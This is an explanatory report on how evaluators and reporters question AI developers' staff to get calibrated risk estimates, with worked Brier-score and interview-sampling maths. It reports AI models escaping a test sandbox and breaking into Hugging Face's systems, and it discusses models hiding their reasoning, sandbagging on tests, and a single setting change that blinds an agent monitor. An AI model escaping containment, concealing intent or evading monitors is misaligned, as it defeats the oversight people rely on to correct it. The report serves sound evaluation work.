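# How external evaluators and journalists obtain calibrated risk estimates from AI developers' staff

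## What developers' staff know and what a calibrated estimate is

Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI train the most advanced artificial intelligence models and know a good deal about them that nobody else does. Governments, insurers, customers and the wider public want to know how likely these models are to cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems without being told to. Evaluators and reporters try to find out by questioning the developers' staff. Evaluators are people or organizations outside a developer who assess its models, its safeguards or its claims about risk. Both groups rely on informants, who are current or former employees who give them information, with or without the employer's permission. They want a calibrated estimate of risk, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often things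 really happen. Most of the difficulty is in turning what an employee has seen into such an estimate.

### What public testing cannot show

Evaluators who test a model before its release can often do little more than type questions and read the answers, as anyone can after release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that developers often restrict evaluators to this "black-box" access, give them limited and often unverifiable information, and allow them days rather than weeks. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Published results do not make up for these limits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or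 shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

Training is the clearest case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. The search is much less useful if training has penalised the model for writing such reasoning down. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in an appendix how Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic said this in its answers to an assurance checklist (a list of assumptions to confirm or deny in writing). When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and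 revised parts of its report. Questioning the model would not have revealed this. According to the same appendix, Anthropic also shared estimates of how far it had scaled up computing between models, but METR had no direct way to check them.

Internal failures are also hard to see from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this case alongside three break-ins by Anthropic's models, which Anthropic did not notice at first, and one by a Meta model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, wanted to know how OpenAI's employees decided to test and supervise an unreleased model, what they did when they found models coordinating to escape, and how soon they resumed training.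 The victim of a break-in can study its own logs, but it cannot learn these things from them.

Developers also use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The risk depends on which tasks and permissions staff have given the models, who monitors them, and whether the monitoring works. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one software setting would cause the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making the monitors much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

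Staff do not always know which safeguards are switched on. In the chemical and biological weapons section of its risk report, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous material. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier. An employee who said in good faith during those months that the filter was working would have been wrong.

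### Observations, judgements and forecasts

Informants make three kinds of statement, and each needs its own kind of check.

"This test was skipped" is an observation. It is already true or false, and an evaluator can settle it with a test log, a dated message or the account of a second person who was in the room. "The model cannot replace a junior researcher" is a judgement, and checking it requires first defining "replace" and specifying which researcher is meant. An evaluator could then give the same month of work to the model and to several junior researchers, and have graders mark the results without knowing who produced them. People could still dispute whether the month was typical of the job. "It will be able to within a year" is a forecast, which can be checked later if the speaker has named a date and a test that both sides accept. A single forecast that comes true shows little about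 the forecaster, so the speaker should also attach a probability and make more than one forecast.

In practice employees mix these. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, an article on a wave of resignations in 2024, has examples of all three. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, complained that the team was "struggling for compute" although the company had promised it 20% of its computing power. Allocation records could confirm or refute that. He also thought that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That is a judgement, and to assess it an outsider would need to know what he was comparing the culture with. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work).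 That is a forecast with no date and no agreed test of responsible behaviour.

A more recent dispute shows why it matters to separate observations from judgements. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account, which contains both. His observation is that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He also judges that the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI denies this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Confirming Korbak's account of the meeting would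 not establish why OpenAI fired him.

Companies also describe risk in words that readers can interpret differently. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed that year, put the risk of sabotage with catastrophic consequences at "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader may take that to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in a hundred thousand, and no later event could show which of them had read it correctly.

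Some judgements have formal consequences, such as whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy, for example, has included a threshold for autonomy, and in 2025 the company gave METR the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 fell below it. A developer can base this judgement largely on test scores while the tests are hard enough, but once models pass nearly all of them, the scores no longer distinguish a model below the threshold from one above it. By February 2026 this had happened to most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. The company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion, partly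 because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if, of all the things to which they give a 20% chance, about one in five happens, and likewise for every other percentage they use. The usual measure of how good a set of probabilities was is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form for yes-or-no events it is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

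Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of events, p is the probability the person gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose six of ten events happen. Someone who says 90% every time misses by 0.1 on the six that happen and by 0.9 on the four that do not, so their average squared error is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Someone who says 60% every time has an average squared error of (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, which makes them the better guide despite being less confident. Even a person who knew nothing and said 50% every time would do better than the one who said 90%, with an average squared error of 0.25.

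The score has a property that matters when the person answering has reasons to exaggerate or to play things down. Suppose that an event's true probability is q and that someone states p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot reduce the term q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. In the example, q is 0.6, so the first term is 0.24, and a person who says 90% adds 0.09 to their expected score. A forecaster who wants a low score therefore does best to state what they believe, but an employee who cares more about the company's reputation than about the score does not have this reason to do so.

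Someone who gives 60% to each of ten events, six of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likelier events from the less likely ones. Suppose a colleague gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 40% to the other five, two of which happen. The colleague is just as well calibrated but gets a better Brier score, 0.20 rather than 0.24 (lower is better), for making that distinction.

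Ten events is also a small sample. But if the events were independent and each really had a 90% chance, six or fewer would happen in only about one in eighty such sets, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the confident forecaster's result. It would be a plausible explanation with three events, and few informants have even three forecasts on record that anyone could score.

### Catastrophes and the questions that stand in for them

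The method fails for the events that people worry about most. Suppose one employee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely if the first figure is right and 99% likely if the second is, so they would be only weak evidence for the second figure over the first. The employees' Brier scores for those years would be 0.0001 and 0.000001. An employee who said zero every year would have a perfect score until the first catastrophe.

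Before OpenAI fired him, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the remark. It is good evidence that a well-placed researcher was badly worried, but it can't be checked as a measurement of the risk, because it gives no date and only a lower bound, and no one would be alive to score it if it came true.

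Evaluators can ask about nearer events. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, to "calibrate expectations" and reveal surprises. A developer's staff could estimate how likely it is that the next model will reach a given score, or that the company will rule by a certain date that a model has crossed a capability threshold. They could also estimate what share of deliberately planted sabotage a monitor will catch, or how likely outsiders are to find a new way past the monitor in three weeks of trying. METR already lists two such exercises, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one with Redwood Research, another safety group, at OpenAI in October, and the testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

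These substitutes have weaknesses. The developer usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a forecast about the crossing is partly a forecast about the developer's decision, and the question has to specify what evidence will count. A good record on near-term questions also carries over only partly to questions about severe harm. An engineer may predict test scores very well but have no special insight into whether a model with those scores would ever do great harm, or whether anyone would stop it in time. A bad record is still informative, because there is little reason to trust someone's one-in-a-thousand estimate when the things they call 90% likely happen six times in ten.

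### Evaluators and reporters

Evaluators and reporters may put the same question to the same employee and be free to do quite different things with the answer.

| | Evaluators | Reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To judge whether a model, a safeguard or a risk claim stands up | To tell the public something true and important that it did not know |
| Permission | The developer grants access by agreement and can limit its scope | They need none from the developer, though an informant may break company rules by talking |
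| Duties to sources | They owe the developer confidentiality; what they owe individual staff depends on the agreed terms | They owe informants whatever anonymity they promised, and customarily ask the developer for comment |

The agreements differ in how much control the developer has over publication. METR's 2025 review went through publication review, in which the developer reads the text before release and may ask for confidential material to be removed. Anthropic asked for no changes. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic later gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's and waived any right to block what they publish, keeping only the right to request narrow removals. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo Research are stricter about information from employees. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat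 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that.

Reporters are not bound by such a clause. When OpenAI moved its head of preparedness to another job in 2024, CNBC confirmed the move through "sources familiar with the situation", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Such anonymity protects sources but prevents readers from judging how directly those sources knew the facts. Reporters can rarely run the model or read the logs themselves, so they depend more than evaluators do on what people tell them.

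Employees take a risk when they talk to outside evaluators, even with their employer's permission. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote after the company dismissed him.

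## How evaluators gain access to staff and question them

Korbak could talk to METR as part of his job because OpenAI had agreed to METR's investigation. Evaluators generally need such an agreement, since developers decide who gets access. The two sides first agree on scope and confidentiality. The evaluator then reads internal documents, sends written questions, interviews staff, and follows up with the developer about any inconsistencies. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report included all of these steps, and METR described them in unusual detail.

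### Agreeing on scope and confidentiality

METR and Anthropic worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. The official review began on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic sent a draft of its report to a small team at METR. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel but could not share it with the rest of METR's core staff until later. Anthropic wanted METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and on the passages Anthropic planned to redact, without revealing anything confidential.

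In a September 2026 paper on embedded assessments from the research centre GovAI, Charnock and colleagues recommend settling several terms before an assessment starts. Evaluators would see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see (alignment is the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend). The developer would grant further requests by default and explain any refusal. This matters for interviews because evaluators rarely know at the outset which employees they will want to question.

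The terms also cover what happens to the information afterwards. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and Charnock and colleagues expect that developers may withhold documents for fear of similar orders. They suggest evaluators promise to warn the developer of any legal demand for its information, where the law allows. In return, the developer would promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The agreement would also preserve any whistleblowing rights evaluators have.

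Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to models and tokens, the units in which they meter use.

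The scope of an evaluator's agreement also determines which employees the evaluator has reason to meet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator whose agreement covers only the finished model has little reason to question the people who trained it or who supervise its use inside the company.

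### Reading before asking

A few METR employees had already commented informally on earlier drafts of Anthropic's report. In the August draft, METR could see the passages Anthropic meant to remove and the wording that would replace them. Soon afterwards, Anthropic sent a draft critique of the report by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and shared unredacted samples of data from earlier tests of its models' behavior. An internal critique is especially useful to someone preparing questions because it shows what employees doubted before an outsider asked them.

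Anthropic let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR needed Anthropic's permission, but it could then hear Apollo's observations directly.

Charnock and colleagues point out that documents help an evaluator decide whom to interview and which systems to test. For instance, if a developer's own assessment of a monitor turns out to rest on weak attacks, the evaluator can question the people who designed those attacks. Evaluators can also learn from incident logs whether staff noticed past problems and what they did about them. However, preparing these documents slows the work, partly because lawyers may need to remove personal data and material outside the agreed scope.

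A lack of recorded incidents is harder to interpret. When an employee says "we have never seen that", the reason may be that the model is safe or that the company keeps poor logs. Anthropic's report relied in places on not having found any concerning incidents. METR replied that this would be more convincing if the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers.

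### The assurance checklist

An evaluator may rely on facts that appear in none of the documents it receives. METR asks about such facts using its assurance checklist, which it introduced in the summer of 2025 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR could measure the model's abilities and read its reasoning, but both kinds of evidence would have misled it if, for example, training had taught the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that nothing like this had happened.

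METR removed the exact wording of the questions and some other details from the public version of the GPT-5 report, so outsiders could not examine the questions closely. METR's Lucas Sato disclosed this in a comment on the forum LessWrong and said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

For the Anthropic review, METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm each of the ten items on a checklist, with a brief explanation. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

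| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could go wrong if it were false |
|---|---|
| Training did not quietly reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy or AI research | Tests would understate what the model could do if someone restored the ability |
| The model has no surprising features that METR has not heard about, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies | METR would be judging a weaker system than the real one |
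| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible token (a word or part of one) and the next | It could plan something complicated without writing any of it down |
| Anthropic knows of no reason for the written reasoning to look misleadingly clear, honest or innocent; in particular, training did not penalise the model for writing about scheming or deception | Someone reading the reasoning would miss bad intentions |
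| Anthropic has never seen the model deliberately do badly on tests, and ran monitoring that should have caught it | Low scores could be a pretence |
| Anthropic knows of no unusual reason for test results to mislead | METR would trust results that staff already doubted |
| Anthropic has shared everything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of dangerous abilities | METR would miss facts that it did not know to ask about |
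| METR's access and information are enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic has seen | METR's results would fall short of the company's own |
| The model has no known abilities that appear only with tools, settings or methods that METR lacks | METR would conclude that the abilities did not exist |
| METR can read the raw reasoning and not just a summary | The summary could leave out the incriminating part |

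Several of these items cover only what Anthropic knows. A company that has never looked for a reason to distrust its test results can truthfully say that it knows of none. The item on deliberate underperformance is better designed, because the company is asked to confirm both that it was looking for such behaviour and that it saw none. The item on other essential information addresses the problem that METR could not ask about a technique it had never heard of. A company that confirmed this item while hiding such a technique would have made a false statement in writing, and its own employees could recognise it as false.

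Evaluators can reuse written answers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided updated answers to the main claims in an earlier questionnaire, according to METR (2026). Asking what has changed since the last model takes less time than repeating the full questionnaire, and evaluators can then investigate the answers that changed.

Checklist answers are still the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, with auditors depending more on what the company tells them at the lower levels. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors rely less on company statements and see more non-public information. The access they recommend for auditors includes staff interviews. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at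 the fourth level, and they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

### Interviewing staff who have not seen the answers

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. An employee who has read the official answer may repeat it, or may remember something different but assume the company is right. If an employee who hasn't read it gives a different account, one of the two accounts is wrong and the evaluator can ask why. METR planned structured interviews, using prepared questions, so that it could compare employees' accounts with each other and with the checklist.

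Anthropic posted an open call on its Slack for volunteers who knew the relevant subjects. It allowed METR to contact them privately and arrange one-to-one interviews, so they could speak without a manager or colleague listening. METR could also approach employees who had not volunteered, so it did not have to rely entirely on volunteers.

By the time METR published its review on October 28, it had managed to interview only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between what the employee believed and what Anthropic had written on the checklist.

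METR had also asked Anthropic to make the checklist available internally, so that employees could review their employer's answers. This is a useful check because anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. But it also makes the interviews less useful, because METR can no longer question employees blind once they have read the answers. An evaluator who wants both checks should interview staff first and ask the company to circulate its answers afterwards.

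### How many interviews it takes

The value of one consistent interview depends on how likely it was that the interviewee would have contradicted the company if the company had been wrong. Suppose that one of the company's answers is false, and that a fifth of the relevant staff know this and would mention it in an interview. If the evaluator picks n people at random from a large group, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

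1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

One interview has a 20% chance of revealing the contradiction. The chance rises to 67% with five interviews and 89% with ten, and it takes fourteen to exceed 95%.

Suppose also that the evaluator initially thought there was a 30% chance of such an error. One interview that turned up nothing should lower this only to about 26%, but ten such interviews should lower it to about 4%.

Real groups may be small, which helps the evaluator. If only ten people worked on part of the training, and two of them know of the error and would mention it, an evaluator who interviews five of the ten at random has a 78% chance of learning of it, and one who interviews nine is certain to.

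The figure of a fifth is the share of staff who know about the error and would mention it. For example, 40% might know, and half of those might say so. Relying on volunteers can change both proportions. Employees who answer a call from their employer may be more comfortable with the company's account than their colleagues, or less likely to know anything awkward. If only 5% of volunteers know of the error and would mention it, ten interviews have a 40% chance of revealing it. People with a complaint may also be the keenest to talk, which could bias the sample the other way. The evaluator can't easily tell from the interviews which has happened.

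Shared briefings cause a different problem by limiting how much extra interviews help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company meeting has convinced all the staff of the official answer, so that nobody will mention the error. Otherwise, 40% of them would mention it. A single interview has a 20% chance of revealing the error, as before. But ten interviews have only about a 50% chance, and a hundred would do no better.

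| Number of interviews | Random staff, 20% would mention it | Volunteers, 5% would mention it | Even chance that a briefing has silenced everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 50% |

An evaluator can reduce the first problem by choosing interviewees at random from a list of everyone who worked on the system. To avoid the effects of a briefing, it must either find people who missed it, perhaps because they had changed teams or left the company, or read what staff wrote beforehand.

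### The follow-up question about training pressure

After reading the draft and the checklist answers, METR asked Anthropic for more detail on five points. It asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model. It asked how Anthropic had calibrated its estimate of the increase in computing between models, which METR could not verify. It also asked how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

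Anthropic answered some of these questions in writing and others in calls. It sent evidence about the monitors and the persona. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the collection did not closely match the behaviours the monitors were meant to detect. Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report, and that it had received no sabotage-related reports of noncompliance with its safety policy. An outsider can't tell from this how many employees had worries they kept to themselves.

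The correction came in response to the question about training pressure. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If the grader scores only the result, the model gains nothing directly by disguising its reasoning. If the grader also marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by cheating less or by not mentioning it. Either way, a monitor that reads the reasoning will see fewer mentions of cheating.

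Anthropic first judged the pressure "negligible", which gave METR no way to tell how much there had been or how anyone had measured it. When METR asked about its extent, Anthropic had to look for evidence before it could reply, and it then changed its answer to "may not have been negligible".

In its account, METR does not suggest that Anthropic tried to deceive it. The simplest explanation is that whoever filled in the checklist believed the answer, and that nobody had examined the matter closely enough. If so, even many interviews might not have helped, because employees can't contradict an answer they also believe. A request for detail can work even when nobody at the company knows the truth, because somebody has to find out.

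The correction was relevant to one of Anthropic's three main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that the model might have learned in training not to write about bad goals, especially if there had been pressure on its reasoning, and so might show very little sign of having them. METR still "mostly" agreed with the claim, and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage.

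The exchange improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The final version, based on the draft Anthropic sent on October 26, listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic also suggested steps to reduce the pressure on reasoning in future models and published some information about the problem in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests.

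A better answer to the original question would have included a number. Charnock and colleagues cite a later example from Anthropic's 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. An evaluator with access to the training records could check the 8% figure and ask the engineers when the error began and how they had found it.

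### Working inside the developer

METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks, and METR asked its questions through documents, Slack and calls. In an embedded assessment, evaluators have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues describe three sources of information in such an assessment and think most assessments will need all three.

Access to personnel can include interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messaging channels. Staff who build and run safety systems know things that nobody has written down, such as which alerts their colleagues tend to ignore. In a demonstration, an engineer shows the evaluator how a system works, which can help the evaluator design better tests. In meetings, evaluators see how staff decide to release a model or respond to an incident, which may differ from the written procedure.

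Access to documents covers incident reports, logs of what AI agents have done, board minutes and the developer's own safety assessments. Access to infrastructure lets the evaluator use the monitoring systems, code and test environments directly. If an employee says that a monitor covers all of the agents' activity, for example, the evaluator can read the rules that determine what is monitored, then run some activity through the system to check whether the monitor detects it.

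Interviews take up staff time, and live tests can set off false alarms unless the developer labels the evaluator's activity. Developers also lose some control over what their employees disclose. An engineer chatting over lunch may reveal a trade secret or a worry they have never raised with a manager. Messaging channels mix safety matters with personal information and commercial plans, so it is difficult to share only the relevant parts.

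Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may also censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators cannot see. They attribute this to psychological concerns, pressures within the organization and legal worries, citing earlier work on compliance reviews. Self-censorship lowers the share of staff who would mention a problem, so evaluators learn less from any given number of interviews. It can also make evaluators overconfident, because a Slack channel looks equally quiet whether employees have no concerns or are discussing them elsewhere. Evaluators can partly address this by reading messages and minutes written before staff knew about the evaluation.

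A developer that knows the date of a review can tidy up its documents and influence how its staff behave. Unannounced visits would avoid this, but Charnock and colleagues think they would be hard to organize because visitors need security vetting and supervised access. They prefer to have evaluators present continuously, so that they can follow changes as they happen and return to a question weeks later. They also suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the findings, because sharing an office for a long time could weaken the evaluators' independence.

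The early trials were much shorter. METR's exercise at Anthropic lasted three weeks, and the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included six days on site. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, ran from July 21 to August 11, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site, and they used company devices that "never left the premises". This might have made it difficult for employees to tell them something in confidence.

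### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and OpenAI later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

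Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with METR, on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The six METR employees involved received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

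UA.News reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Employees are less likely to censor themselves when answering an outsider's questions if they know that their employer approves. This encouragement may have less effect on someone whose answer would embarrass the company.

When Anthropic announced its three levels of access for evaluators, only METR had the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews at the lowest level. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

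OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will separately assess alignment and monitoring, focusing both times on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

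OpenAI says assessors will receive what each evaluation needs, and it mentions "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

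Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organizations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

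thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented it as a way of keeping its promises under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. On the published terms he is right about the shortfall, at least as far as staff are concerned. An ordinary employee does not need the company's approval before a colleague may talk to them about work.

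A list of approved interviewees causes the same difficulty as a pool of volunteers, except that the developer chooses the people. Even if Apollo interviewed everyone on the list, it could miss a problem known only to people not on it. An employee outside the list could raise such a problem only with OpenAI's knowledge. But Apollo did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so it can at least tell readers how these rules affected what it could ask.

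## How to ask staff for probabilities

An evaluator who can reach the right employees still has to word the question, choose which answers the form allows, and decide what to do about answers that look like mistakes. Each of these choices can change the result, as an Anthropic survey shows. In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR saw the questions and published its criticisms in May.

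### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's policy then included a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests that had helped to rule this out for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, in a task on speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 made the code up to 190 times faster with the company's standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work.

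Anthropic therefore asked its staff whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model run code, keep notes and take many steps in a row) could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level or "L4" researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the models' heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who have not used a model much may not know what it can do.

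At first, 11 of the 16 said that replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with three months of improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the last five. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

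Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." This was inaccurate. Anthropic had told METR privately that one participant never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) correctly reports that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly. This was only one reply in sixteen, but that person's first answer had been among the five higher ones. METR treated the error as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

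### Why 1% and 45% looked the same

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an engineer who put the chance at 1% would tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold whether all sixteen put the chance at 1% or all sixteen put it at 45%.

The difference grows if a developer keeps relying on such a form. Suppose four models in a row get this clean result, and each has an independent chance of having crossed the threshold. If that chance is 1% per model, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the four has crossed it. If it is 45% per model, the chance that at least one has crossed it is about 91%.

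Anthropic could reasonably infer from the final answers that nearly all of the sixteen thought the model more likely than not to fall short of the threshold. But its report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low", citing the model's limited abilities. That argument requires the chance of crossing the threshold to be small, which the form could not establish. The risk could still be very low even if the chance of crossing were 45%, because a catastrophe requires more than crossing the threshold.

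METR recommended either adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. The second is better, because a single option for everything below 1% would still combine very different beliefs, such as 1 in 200 and 1 in 100,000. But people tend to write "1%" when they mean "practically never". A form could ask them to state anything below 5% as odds, such as 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000, so that they at least have to choose how unlikely they think it is.

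If staff can answer with any percentage, the developer has to decide how to combine the answers. If fifteen people say 1% and one says 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 4.7%. A developer could choose whichever it prefers, so it should publish every answer (without names) and specify the main summary statistic before anyone replies. The 60% answer also deserves attention, because it may come from a misreading or from the one person who has used the experimental tools that more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on the coding task.

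### Wording and selective follow-up

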